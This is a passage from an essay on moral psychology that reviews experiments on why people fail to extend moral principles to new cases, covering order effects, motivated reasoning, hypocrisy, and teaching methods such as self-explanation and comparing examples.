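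Another case separates these judgements. A law bans weapons at large events to prevent crimes and accidents. Gabriela has diabetes and must measure her blood sugar every three hours, so she takes her glucose meter to a three-and-a-half-hour play. The meter has a needle that can injure someone. Participants rate separately how much they agree that she carried a weapon, that she broke the law and that she deserves moral criticism. Someone who thinks the needle is technically a weapon may be reading the law too literally, but only someone who also thinks Gabriela deserves criticism has made the same mistake as the boy in the sickroom.

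Ursula's case is the opposite. She takes large doses of LSD, drives and kills four pedestrians, but the law only forbids driving after drinking alcohol. Her conduct is so obviously dangerous that nobody needs the law to see what is wrong with it. People who condemn her may therefore be reacting to the four deaths rather than extending the reason for the law about alcohol. The boy has no such prompt when he picks up his brother's phone, because nothing terrible happens when he reads it.

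### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

*When it is not out of line to get out of line*, by Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, provides the best evidence that ordinary people can look beyond a rule's wording without being told its purpose. The paper studies the rule against jumping a queue. Most people know this rule and know that it has exceptions, but hardly anyone has learned a list of them.

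The researchers proposed that people find the exceptions by universalising, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. If one person doesn't vote in a national election, the result will almost certainly be the same, but the election might collapse if everyone felt free not to vote. The words "felt free to" matter because it would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone were free to become one, since most people don't want to.

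Participants watched clips of a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to get it faster. On some of the 39 maps, the water was easy to reach from many sides, so everyone could have left the queue without getting in each other's way. On others, the only route was a narrow path that a rush would have blocked. Forty-nine people rated how morally acceptable it was to leave the queue. Another 50 estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave.

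Universalising can give a different answer from simply looking at the results. Suppose that only four people are queuing and the last, Dan, jumps the queue. These numbers are invented and count the steps each person takes to get water and return.

| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone queues | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Only Dan jumps the queue | 12 | 22 | 32 | 15 | 81 |
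| Everyone rushes for the water | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 170 |

Kwon and colleagues measured the change in overall welfare as the total time saved compared with queuing, divided by the time the last person takes when everyone queues. Dan saves 25 steps by jumping the queue and each of the others loses 2, for a total saving of 19 steps and a score of 19/40, or about +0.48. If everyone rushed for the water, they would lose 70 steps in total, for a score of −70/40, or −1.75. Someone who looks only at total welfare should therefore approve of what Dan did, while someone who universalises should not.

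The researchers used a computer simulation to predict what would happen on each map if everyone left the queue. Each character took the shortest route to the water and replanned at every step to get round the others. The researchers then tested whether these predictions helped explain people's moral ratings after accounting for the actual effects on welfare, inequality, and the time and queue places people lost.

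All the measures together correlated with the average ratings at 0.89. Leaving out universalising reduced this to 0.84, a modest but statistically reliable drop. On one map with a narrow path, people thought jumping the queue was wrong even though it increased overall welfare and equality and did very little harm. When the researchers analysed each participant separately, universalising helped predict the ratings of 64% of them. No participant condemned queue-jumping on every map.

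The people giving moral ratings had not been asked to imagine everyone leaving the queue. In earlier research on universalising, participants were told what would happen if everyone acted the same way. These raters had to work it out for themselves, on maps they had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only apply the letter of a rule, or can only repeat verdicts they have already learned.

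It is less clear that they were imagining a rush. Someone who had only learned that queue-jumping is worse in tight spaces would give many of the same answers. The second group's estimates also depended partly on how things had turned out for the one person who left the queue, which suggests that people don't easily separate what happened from what would happen if everyone left.

Every clip in this experiment started with a queue, so nobody had to notice that the rule about queues was relevant. In everyday life, a man who would never jump a queue might book tables at four restaurants for Saturday night and decide at the last minute which one to go to. If everyone felt free to do that, restaurants would turn people away and then stand half empty. He could probably work this out in seconds if asked, but he may never think to ask himself, because a booking website doesn't look like a queue.

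Universalising also depends on how people describe what they are doing. The boy could ask what would happen if everyone felt free to read other people's messages, and conclude that nobody could confide in anyone. Or he could ask what would happen if everyone felt free to glance at a brother's phone left unlocked on the kitchen table, and conclude that brothers would start locking their phones. To choose the first description, he already has to see that his brother's privacy is what matters.

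The boy may not need to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. That question helps with queue-jumping, because one queue-jumper may do almost no harm. But the boy wrongs his brother by reading his messages even if nobody else ever reads anyone else's messages.

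## Is this a known bias?

A boy who respects his sister's diary but reads his brother's messages is judging two similar cases differently, and psychologists already know several reasons why people do that. The wording of a case, the case they considered just before it, or their own stake in the answer can sway them. These are biases in the usual sense, because something that shouldn't count affects people's judgement in a predictable way. If one of them explains the boy's mistake, the mistake hardly needs a separate name.

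The explanations make different predictions. Reminding a boy of the diary should be enough if he just hasn't thought of it, but if he badly wants to know what his brother says about him, he may respond with an excuse.

### One rescue and a rule for rescues

*Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,310 participants in total. In the first, some people imagined that a volcano had erupted and they had time to save either a doctor who does a life-saving heart operation that very few others can perform, or a person who had been unemployed for a long time. They were asked whether they would give the doctor priority. Others considered a government policy of giving priority to people who contribute more to society, with the same doctor as the example. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), support averaged 5.28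 for saving the doctor and 3.80 for the policy, a gap of 0.93 standard deviations among 154 people.

This resembles a framing effect, where people respond differently to the same choice depending on how it is described. But a government policy covers many more people than a case involving one doctor, and officials might abuse it. Caviola and his colleagues therefore wrote a much narrower rule for a later experiment with 333 people. It applied only when a doctor and an unemployed person both urgently needed the only available kidney, their medical need was equal, and nothing else counted against choosing the doctor. A second scenario involved a burning building.

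| Proposal | Support, kidney | Support, fire |
|---|---|---|
| Save the doctor this time | 5.10 | 5.08 |
| Save the doctor now, and adopt a rule for all such cases | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Adopt the rule before any such case has happened | 3.91 | 3.68 |

People who read the middle version saw the case and the rule together, so poor recall can't explain why they were less supportive. Fear of what the rule might lead to doesn't easily explain it either. In a separate experiment with 357 people, some participants learned that the rule would lapse the next day, so it would affect only the patients already waiting. Their support averaged 4.09, about the same as for a lasting rule (4.22) and well below support for a single decision (4.97). Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that participants could still have worried about the signal the rule would send to the hospital's new managers.

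They then had 298 people consider the fire, with some judging only one proposal and others judging both on the same page.

| How people judged | Single decision | Rule | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal each | 5.15 | 4.06 | 0.68 |
| Both together | 4.57 | 4.33 | 0.22 |

Of those who saw both the single decision and the rule, 75% rated them the same, 17% preferred the single decision and 8% preferred the rule. Caviola and his colleagues argue that people with a good reason for treating the two differently would have kept doing so, and that most participants evidently couldn't find one. That seems right for many of them, though the 17% who preferred the single decision may have had a reason. Two nearly identical questions on one page also put some pressure on people to look consistent.

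The comparison mainly lowered support for saving the doctor and hardly changed support for the rule. People became consistent by backing away from their verdict on the single case rather than by extending the reason for it. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, instead found a shift in favour of good outcomes. His participants considered policies that damaged a resource to prevent greater damage, or that let the greater damage happen. When they judged a policy alone, their approval depended partly on their moral rules. When they judged both options together, they were influenced by the total harm, but no longer by whether someone caused or allowed it. Judging cases side by side can therefore make people more consistent without showing that they have settled on the right principle.

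Caviola and his colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. People may expect a rule to have worse consequences, such as officials favouring their friends. They may also find a rule more unfair, though the researchers admit that this comes close to restating that people dislike it. People may hate weighing one life against another unless they are forced to, as they are in an emergency but not in a policy meeting. Or they may want a person to consider each patient's circumstances instead of having a formula decide. The researchers suspect that people cite bad consequences partly as an excuse they find afterwards. In their last experiment, 188 people read about throwing one passenger off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. Nobody had to rank passengers by usefulness, but support was still higher for doing it once (4.55) than for a rule (3.69).

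All these people accepted a reason in one case and were reluctant to generalise it. The boy does the reverse if he agrees that people's secrets are their own and then ignores this at the kitchen table. He also has to get from a diary to a phone, whereas the narrow rule covered the same case that people had approved. Framing could still contribute to his mistake. He might say that "checking" his brother's phone is fine but that "reading his private messages" would be wrong. If changing those words changes his answer, the wording is at least partly responsible for the mistake.

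### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though philosophers can state the principles and have often argued about the very cases that psychologists use. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, 62% endorsed the distinction between a means and a side effect (the doctrine of double effect) when the order made the difference between the cases stand out, compared with 46% when the cases came in the other order.

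*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a later study in which the same two researchers gave expertise a better chance to reduce the bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a switch case and a case in which someone either pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or drops a person in front of it through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, which broadly fits the one-way influence that Wiegmann and Waldmann described.

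When the switch came first, 24% of participants rated it and the push as equally bad, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order must therefore have affected at least a fifth of them, and philosophers were not reliably less affected than other participants. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the proportion who rated the two acts in their pair as equally bad rose from 26% to 56% when the order was reversed. That group had only 99 people, so the result doesn't show that specialists are worse than other philosophers, but it gives no sign that they are better.

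Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the first case as the others (a median of 98 seconds against 49), but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems.

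The same philosophers were susceptible to framing. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79% when the same options were worded in terms of how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

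Given these results, ignorance and forgetfulness probably don't explain the whole problem. Many of these philosophers knew the doctrine of double effect, and the researchers came close to asking them to think of the next case. But the evidence that order affects which principles people endorse is weaker than the evidence that it affects their verdicts. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, so the earlier difference did not reappear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that too few participants met the original conditions for a proper comparison.

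They also remain surprised by their main result. They wouldn't expect Thomson, for instance, to change her verdict because she read the cases in a different order. Trolley problems are hard, so someone who wavers over the switch might still notice at once that a surgeon has a conflict of interest. An order effect occurs only when one case closely follows another, and the boy may not have thought about the diary for months.

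### Picking the principle that suits

*The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) examines cases where people might want a particular answer for political reasons, unlike the experiments on order, where nobody gained anything from one answer rather than another. The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. 87% said race should make no difference, and 87% said the same of nationality.

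Another 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half of them, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic; for the rest, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students judged the act and rated general statements, such as that we should never kill innocent people even for a better result. Liberals were more willing to accept killing one person to save many when the victim was Chip. The victim's name made no reliable difference to more conservative students.

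In that version, both the victim and the people he saved varied, so the researchers gave 176 participants a lifeboat version in which only the victim's name differed. Liberals again favoured the sacrifice more when the victim was named Chip. When the researchers asked some of these participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92% said no.

Conservatives showed a version of the bias too. Among 144 students who read about an attack in Iraq, conservatives accepted civilian deaths more readily when American troops killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference. In a final experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words or words about multiculturalism. Those who saw patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths (4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale), though the overall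 pattern barely reached statistical significance.

In most of these experiments each person judged only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both the Tyrone and Chip stories, one after the other. The students' ratings of the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and 24 students gave identical ratings to both. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. The first victim influenced which principle they chose, and they then applied the same principle to the second.

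All 38 said race should not count. This matters because a liberal might otherwise have defended the difference, for instance by pointing to a long history of white people benefiting at Black people's expense. Some may have said only what they thought respectable, but their consistent answers suggest they meant it.

These students must have noticed that the two stories were alike, since little had changed except the names. They could choose between principles, and their sympathies apparently influenced which one they chose. Vohs et al. (2013) describe this as searching for rules that support the interpretation a person wants. The boy may do the same when he picks up his brother's phone, telling himself that brothers shouldn't have secrets from each other. If he would be outraged to find his brother reading *his* messages, he has the principle of privacy and can apply it to phones.

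### Judging oneself and one's own side

The boy would then look like a hypocrite. Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out that people who accuse someone of hypocrisy usually see the two cases as essentially identical and assume the hypocrite is dishonest or deceiving himself. That assumption is unfair to anyone who honestly failed to see the likeness. An experiment on hypocrisy therefore needs two cases that are obviously the same to everyone.

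In a 2007 study by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, 76 participants were each paired with a stranger and could choose which of them got a short, easy task and which got a long, tedious one, or let a fair random procedure decide. Most gave themselves the easy task. Jones (2011) reports that they rated the fairness of their own conduct at about 4 on a seven-point scale, while people who watched someone else do the same rated it at about 3. According to Northeastern University, people were as lenient towards members of their own group as towards themselves, even when the group was new and based on something trivial.

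The finding about groups has not held up well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 people, randomly labelled "overestimators" or "underestimators" of dots on a screen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* reports that participants generally thought members of the other group had acted as fairly as they had. Only those who identified strongly with their group favoured it. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans did judge members of the other party less fair for making the same choice. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, while Robertson and her colleagues call the evidence mixed. These results suggest that political rivalry biases judgements of fairness more than an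 arbitrary label, which has little effect.

In 2008, Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that this leniency takes mental effort. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Begley explains that volunteers who had to memorise seven numbers before judging their own selfish choice judged it as harshly as they judged other people's. They presumably had too little attention left to think up excuses. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) reports a similar result from 150 students, who judged everyday wrongs committed by themselves and by others. Without a distraction, they were about 0.50 points more lenient towards themselves. The difference fell to 0.03 with a string of letters and numbers to remember, and rose to 1.01 after a tiring exercise in self-control.

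These effects are suspiciously large. Students who had to remember the harder string said it interfered with their reading only slightly (2.9 out of 7, against 2.1 for those with an easy string), yet it almost eliminated the double standard. If the result is real, distraction could be used to test whether an error depends on making excuses. It should reduce errors of that kind, but make it harder to see that a surgeon's fees correspond to a judge's shares.

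People also don't always favour themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe a 2013 study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich in which philosophers' verdicts depended on whether they or someone else had done the act. The effect was about as large as in non-philosophers, but in the opposite direction. A difference between how people judge themselves and others therefore doesn't by itself show self-interest.

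### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts about someone like Ruth, who objects to the judge's shares but not to her surgeon's fees. Most entries are inferences from experiments on other tasks. In the table, "hint" means only a vague reminder of the judge.

| Explanation | Does a hint help? | Does side-by-side judgement help? | Does the error favour the person's interests or group? | Can the person state the principle? |
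|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | Yes, often enough by itself | Yes, because it supplies the earlier case | Not especially | Yes |
| Failed matching | Little | Sometimes, especially if someone points out the parallels | Not especially | Usually |
| Missing reason | Little | Little, though they may copy the first verdict | Not especially | No, or only by rote |
| Framing | Only if it prompts a comparison | Often, but the shared verdict may be the wrong one | Not necessarily | Often |
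| Motivated reasoning | Little, and it may prompt an excuse | Yes if the cases are almost identical, otherwise they may find a difference | Yes | Yes, but they may prefer another one |

No single column is enough to identify the cause. Side-by-side judgement may help with failed recall, framing and motivated reasoning, so an improvement there is weak evidence for any one of them. The hint is more informative because it distinguishes failed recall from most of the other causes. The last column also needs careful interpretation, since people can follow a principle they can't state.

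Framing is the easiest to confuse with failed recall, since new wording can also change what comes to mind. Researchers could separate the two by including people who have never read about the judge. If these people's answers also change when the payments are called "speaking fees" rather than "money from the manufacturer", the wording must have an effect of its own, because they had no earlier case to remember.

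Suppose researchers recruit several groups of 100 people who all think the judge should step aside, then ask each group about the surgeon. The numbers are invented.

| What the group receives | People who object to the surgeon's fees |
|---|---|
| No help | 30 |
| A vague reminder of the judge | 50 |
| An explanation of how the cases correspond | 75 |
| The same explanation, but the surgeon is the participant's own brother | 45 |

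If the groups are otherwise alike, roughly 20 people in every 100 needed only the reminder, and another 25 needed help with matching. A family tie then stopped about 30 from objecting. The 25 who still didn't object after the explanation may lack the reason, or they may have found a relevant difference, such as patients being able to get a second opinion. The researchers would have to ask them, and would also need the check with an unpaid surgeon.

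### One bias or several

The case for a single bias is weak, because we'd expect one bias to respond to the same remedy throughout, and these errors don't. In the tumour experiments, most of the improvement came from a one-sentence reminder, and the students had no personal stake in the answer. Philosophers already knew the relevant principles, yet the order of the cases affected their judgments even when they had more time to think. In the political experiments, the direction of the error depended on which side the participants supported.

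Not every cause of this failure is a bias. A boy who infers a narrow rule from narrow examples may have reasoned well, and someone who never understood why judges recuse themselves still has something to learn. Failed recall is harder to classify. People tend to recall cases that look like the one in front of them, and this systematic tendency sometimes causes moral mistakes. But cases that look alike usually do call for similar treatment, and nobody has time to search everything they remember. The failure might be better described as a limit on learning and memory that leads to predictable mistakes.

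The evidence best supports several causes with the same outcome. Framing, order effects and motivated reasoning are biases, but the others mostly are not. The causes can also combine. Ruth's surgeon may be slow to think of the judge because judging seems unrelated to knee surgery, and may then readily find a difference between their situations because he likes the money.

Researchers know much less about how often each cause is responsible in ordinary life. The experiments on recall mostly used puzzles with no moral content. The experiments on framing, order and political motives showed participants the whole dilemma and told them to judge it, which gave them almost no chance to overlook the moral question.

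## What helps people extend a principle

Because the failure has several causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Reminding Ruth of the judge helps only if she already has the principle but hasn't thought of it, and it takes a friend who noticed the surgeon's fees before she did. Parents and teachers rarely know which new cases a learner will meet, so they have to change something beforehand, such as what the learner takes from the first case or how the learner responds when two of his or her own verdicts conflict.

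### Asking for the reason instead of giving it

Parents who want a child to understand a rule usually tell the child the reason, but Walker and Lombrozo asked five- and six-year-olds to give the reason themselves. Children this age tend to tie a story's lesson to its details. For example, some children have decided that a story's lesson was to be kind to three-legged dogs.

In the first study, 48 children each heard one of four illustrated stories. In one story, the tall people of Talleg laugh at a boy called Jocko and won't play with him, then change their minds and have a wonderful time. Halfway through and again at the end, the experimenter asked 24 of the children why something had happened ("why was Jocko sad?"). The other 24 only had to say whether it had happened ("was Jocko sad?"). The experimenter said "Okay!" to every answer and gave no hints.

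The children then did several tasks to find out whether they had grasped the lesson:

- In the easier matching task, they chose between two new stories about the same unfamiliar characters, only one of which had the original lesson.
- In the harder matching task, one story had the original characters and a different lesson, and the other had new characters and the original lesson. (In the second kind of story, children avoid Jenny because she walks on her hands, until one of them lets her join them.)
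- In the theme task, they chose the most important thing they had learned from two statements, such as "good things come to those who wait" and "plants take a long time to grow".
- They also said in their own words what the most important thing was.

Children who had explained did better on the easier matching task and the theme task, where the other group did no better than guessing. On the harder matching task, neither group did better than guessing. Half of the explainers stated the lesson in their own words, compared with a third of the others. Walker and Lombrozo report this last difference as statistically significant, but with only 24 children in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

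The second study compared explaining with being told, using three groups of 32 children. One group explained, one reported what had happened, and the experimenter told the third group the moral, for example that it's okay to be friends with people who are different from you. All the children learned what a "lesson" in a story is, which may be why all three groups now did well on the easier matching task and the theme task.

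| | Explained | Heard the moral | Reported events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on five tasks | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Stated the lesson in their own words | 41% | 34% | 13% |
| Applied it to a real situation | 84% | 72% | 63% |

On the harder matching task, only the children in the explaining group did better than chance. Children who had heard the moral could often repeat it, but they did no better than children who had only reported events when they had to choose between a story with familiar characters and one that shared the lesson. Similarly, the boy can say that privacy matters but still reads the phone.

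For the real situation, the experimenter described going to buy flowers for a mother's birthday. The experimenter and a brother had a dollar each, but the big bunches cost two dollars. Children who had heard a story about families combining their colours to paint a picture for the queen could suggest combining the money. This is a longer step than matching one story to another, but the evidence here is fairly weak. The difference between explaining and hearing the moral could be chance, and 63% of the children who had only reported events also gave a suitable answer. Many of them would presumably have thought of sharing without the story.

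Only 29% of the explanations in the first study and 9% in the second had anything to do with the lesson. Walker and Lombrozo think that trying to explain helps even when the explanation misses the lesson, because people who look for an explanation prefer a simple, broad one. To work out why Jocko was sad, a child has to think about what makes people sad in general, and being left out is a better answer than being short in Talleg.

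If so, asking for explanations mainly affects how broad a rule a child learns. It encourages broader rules, counteracting the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. It doesn't work simply by making children pay attention, since the three groups in the second study remembered the story about equally well.

Brockbank, Lombrozo and colleagues (2023), in *Ask me why, don't tell me why*, found a larger effect in a task with no moral content. An experimenter showed 46 five- and six-year-olds a card with, for example, two squares on it, and said that in her game it went with a card showing two circles, not one showing a square and a triangle. Half of the children explained her choice, and the other half only pointed out which card she had chosen. When the children took their own turns, those who had explained picked the card with the same relation an average of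 4.78 times out of six, compared with 1.44 for the others and three expected from guessing.

The benefit varied with what the children said. The 15 who mostly mentioned the relation ("because they are doubles") averaged 5.73. The six who mostly mentioned individual shapes averaged 2.50, which was not reliably better than the children who hadn't explained anything. Perhaps a poor explanation doesn't help, or perhaps children who had already spotted the pattern found it easier both to explain and to use. Despite the paper's title, nobody told any of the children why the cards matched, so this experiment compares explaining with watching examples. The evidence that asking children for an explanation works better than giving them one comes from the stories.

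Giving children an explanation may work better when they are slightly older. Vasilyeva, Ruggeri and Lombrozo, in *When and How Children Use Explanations to Guide Generalizations*, showed 108 children aged four to seven some invented objects, including a "dax" that is sticky because it has special tape on one side. The children then guessed whether a hidden object was sticky, knowing only one fact about it, such as that it had the same tape. The six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to say yes if that fact matched the explanation they had heard. The four- and five-year-olds did not reliably use the explanation this way.

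Adults do something similar. Vasilyeva and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which people learned that furniture movers have a hard time financing a house, and readily inferred that secretaries do too, since low pay would explain both. They were less willing to infer from movers' bad backs that secretaries have them too, because lifting pianos would explain one and sitting at a desk the other. So a child can use a parent's reason to judge how far to generalise. But the experimenter told the children what the hidden object had in common with the first one, whereas nobody tells the boy that his brother wants his phone kept private.

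Good questions also don't always work. Walker and Lombrozo describe an earlier programme of 14 lessons in which primary school children read stories, discussed their themes with a teacher and practised applying them. Afterwards, second and third graders could state the themes they had discussed but not the themes of new material. This is a reason for caution about the laboratory studies, which tested children straight after the story.

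### Comparing two examples

A child who has learned a broad lesson still has to think of it at the right time. In the tumour experiments, stating the principle behind the fortress story in a sentence hardly helped students use it, while adding a second story did. Analogical encoding, a way of learning, builds on this result. The learner studies two examples together and works out what they have in common, and so remembers the shared principle instead of either example.

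Suppose Ruth compares the judge with a man who is judging a village cake competition that his daughter has entered. For each case, she writes down who decides, who depends on the decision and what the person deciding has to gain. She leaves out the courtroom and the cakes, since neither appears in both cases. In both, someone who is supposed to decide fairly on other people's behalf would benefit from one of the possible decisions. If she remembers that, she is more likely to think of it when she reads about the surgeon than she was to think of the courtroom.

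Two cases about judges would be much less useful, because both would involve a courtroom and Ruth might conclude that the principle is about courts. A good pair differs in everything except the reason. Comparing cases also makes Ruth practise matching their parts, which she will have to do again with the surgeon, so it should help with matching as well as recall.

In *Analogical Encoding Fosters Ethical Decision Making* (2020), Kim and Loewenstein tested this kind of training in three experiments, using hypothetical scenarios and a task that measured people's behavior. In each experiment, the training improved people's knowledge of an ethical principle, and those who knew it better were more likely to notice that a decision raised a moral issue and to decide ethically. This is the most direct support for the idea that Ruth overlooks the surgeon's conflict of interest because she is a novice,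 not because she doesn't care.

The behavioural task matters because people who have just studied a principle can easily say they would follow it. But volunteers in an experiment know that somebody is interested in their decisions. In Ruth's case, by contrast, a month separates the judge from the surgeon, and she has a sore knee and no reason to think anyone is testing her.

Explaining and comparing can also work together. Walker and Lombrozo describe a 1988 experiment by Ann Brown and Mary Jo Kane on mimicry in animals. Four-year-olds who explained why a caterpillar would want to look like a snake, and then explained a second example, were more likely to apply the idea to a third animal.

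The content of the examples also matters. Thiel, Harkrider and colleagues studied cases for teaching research ethics and found that emotional content helped people remember a case and apply its principle to later decisions. This is encouraging because professional training often relies on dry cases. But an emotion can also be a surface feature. Someone who learned about conflicts of interest from a case about a furious patient may recall the principle when another patient is furious but overlook a conflict of interest when the surgeon involved is charming.

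### Treating like cases alike

Sometimes a person has both cases in mind and still judges them differently. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May discuss consistency reasoning, a way of arguing about such pairs that Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described in 2012. People who reason this way take their reaction to one case and apply it to the other, unless they can find a morally relevant difference.

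In their example, a friend who knows that you love dogs points out how much factory farming resembles dog fighting. You look for a difference and suggest that dogs are intelligent, so she tells you about an equally intelligent pig. You now have to find a better difference or change one of your judgments. Parents use a simpler version when they ask a child who has taken someone's toy, "How would you like it if he did the same thing to you?"

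Consistency reasoning mainly helps with matching, because people have to examine how the cases correspond whenever someone proposes a difference between them. It also helps people who have a firm verdict but can't explain it. For example, someone who thinks cruelty to dogs is wrong can find the comparison with pigs persuasive without having a theory of why it is wrong.

You need some idea of the reason for a rule to tell which differences between cases are relevant. If you think cruelty to dogs is wrong because dogs suffer, the same reason covers pigs, but if you think it is wrong because dogs are our companions and trust us, it doesn't cover most pigs. Comparing dogs with pigs can therefore reveal that two people have different reasons, but it can't settle which reason is right. It also can't settle whether to change the verdict about pigs or the one about dogs, so someone could respond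 by caring less about dogs.

Kumar and May think consistency reasoning contributed to the growing acceptance of gay people. Many straight people learned that a friend or relative they already admired was gay, and reasoned that if nothing was wrong with this person, nothing was wrong with gay strangers. Some people avoided the conclusion by treating their friend as an exception. The account is plausible, but the history doesn't show how much of the change came from reasoning about particular people. Getting to know an outsider could also change people's attitudes without any argument, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model.

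They also interpret the order effect in the trolley experiments as consistency reasoning. On their view, people who have condemned pushing the man off the footbridge are reasonable to then condemn diverting the trolley. That may be true of some participants, but a wish for consistency doesn't explain why the footbridge case left judgements of the rescue push unchanged in Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiments.

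Arguments may not change many minds. In 2018, Matthew Stanley and colleagues reported that people tend to stick to their first moral decision even when they encounter reasons against it. If so, a person who hears that the surgeon is just like the judge will probably keep trusting the surgeon. But Kumar and May cite an experiment in which people judged sex between consenting siblings less harshly after reading that evolution had given humans an automatic aversion to all incest. That argument may have worked because it gave people a reason to distrust their reaction, not just a reason to favor the other side.

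Change can also take far longer than an experiment lasts. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, whose members picket military funerals and denounce homosexuality. She left in 2012 after years of debate with people on Twitter, some of whom had become friends and pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. By her account, she needed their friendliness in order to listen, but might never have changed her views without their arguments. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a test taken straight after an argument could miss much of its effect.

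People change their judgements more readily when they think of the reasons themselves. In one experiment, people rated how acceptable certain immoral acts were. In one of these acts, an airline passenger has a Muslim passenger moved because he doesn't want to sit next to him. Some participants then completed the sentence "It would have been morally acceptable if…", either within 20 seconds or with no time limit, while others only gave the act a title. Those who had imagined different circumstances rated the acts as less wrong than before, even when they had only 20 seconds. The ratings of those who had written titles hardly changed.

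This improvement is strange because participants had learned nothing new about the man on the plane. They imagined, for example, that the Muslim passenger had been rude, and then judged the act more leniently. The boy could excuse himself in the same way, by imagining that his brother wouldn't have minded.

But the exercise might help him in the sickroom. If someone had asked him earlier when it *would* be all right to read the diary, he would probably have thought of his sister giving permission. Imagining exceptions makes people ask what a rule depends on, so it is a promising remedy for over-extension as long as they then check whether the exception is real.

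### What a class can change

Schools and universities teach moral reasoning partly in the hope that students will use it elsewhere. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) reports what Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer believe was the first controlled experiment on whether ordinary philosophy teaching changes students' real-life behaviour. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject, while Schwitzgebel, who had spent years studying the behaviour of ethics professors, expected no detectable difference.

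Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, which argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason and that enjoying the taste of meat is not good enough. The other group read an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group then discussed its article for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. The researchers later obtained records of what 495 of the students had bought at campus restaurants.

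In 2019, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second study, without a charity group, that compared the students' purchases with those of 226 students who were not taking the courses (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). In the table, "larger purchases" are those of at least $4.99.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% (29% in the charity group) | 54% (37% before the class) |
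| Larger purchases with meat, before and after the class | 52% and 45% | 51% and 42% |
| The same in the comparison group | 52% and 52% | No change |
| Students in the meat classes with purchase records | Some of the 495 | 113 |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, though the effect is modest. A fall from 52% to 45% means that about one in seven of the larger purchases that used to contain meat no longer did. One student in seven may have given up meat on campus, or every student may have skipped it one time in seven. Both would produce the same average, but only the first would suggest that the argument had persuaded anyone to follow its conclusion consistently.

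It is also unclear which part of the class had the effect. In the first study, vegetarians led all the discussions of meat, and the video showed factory farms. In the second, the instructors had a variety of diets and only half of the students saw a film. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions or on whether they pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, which 39% did, though it may have had some effect on purchases. Upsetting pictures are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but students may still have responded to each other instead of to Rachels.

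Social influence can change what people eat. Kumar and May describe a study in a campus café, where customers who read that 30% of Americans were starting to eat less meat ordered slightly more meatless meals. Those customers had no new moral reason to avoid meat, so a change in behaviour after a class is weak evidence that students understood the argument.

Students in the class also had to do much less than the boy does. The class taught them a principle and applied it directly to factory-farmed meat, and the researchers then counted meat purchases. Psychologists call it near transfer when the new situation closely resembles the one in which people learned. Students had to remember the argument at lunch and act on it, but they didn't have to work out that it applied. The researchers chose meat partly because it connects the class to everyday life so obviously.

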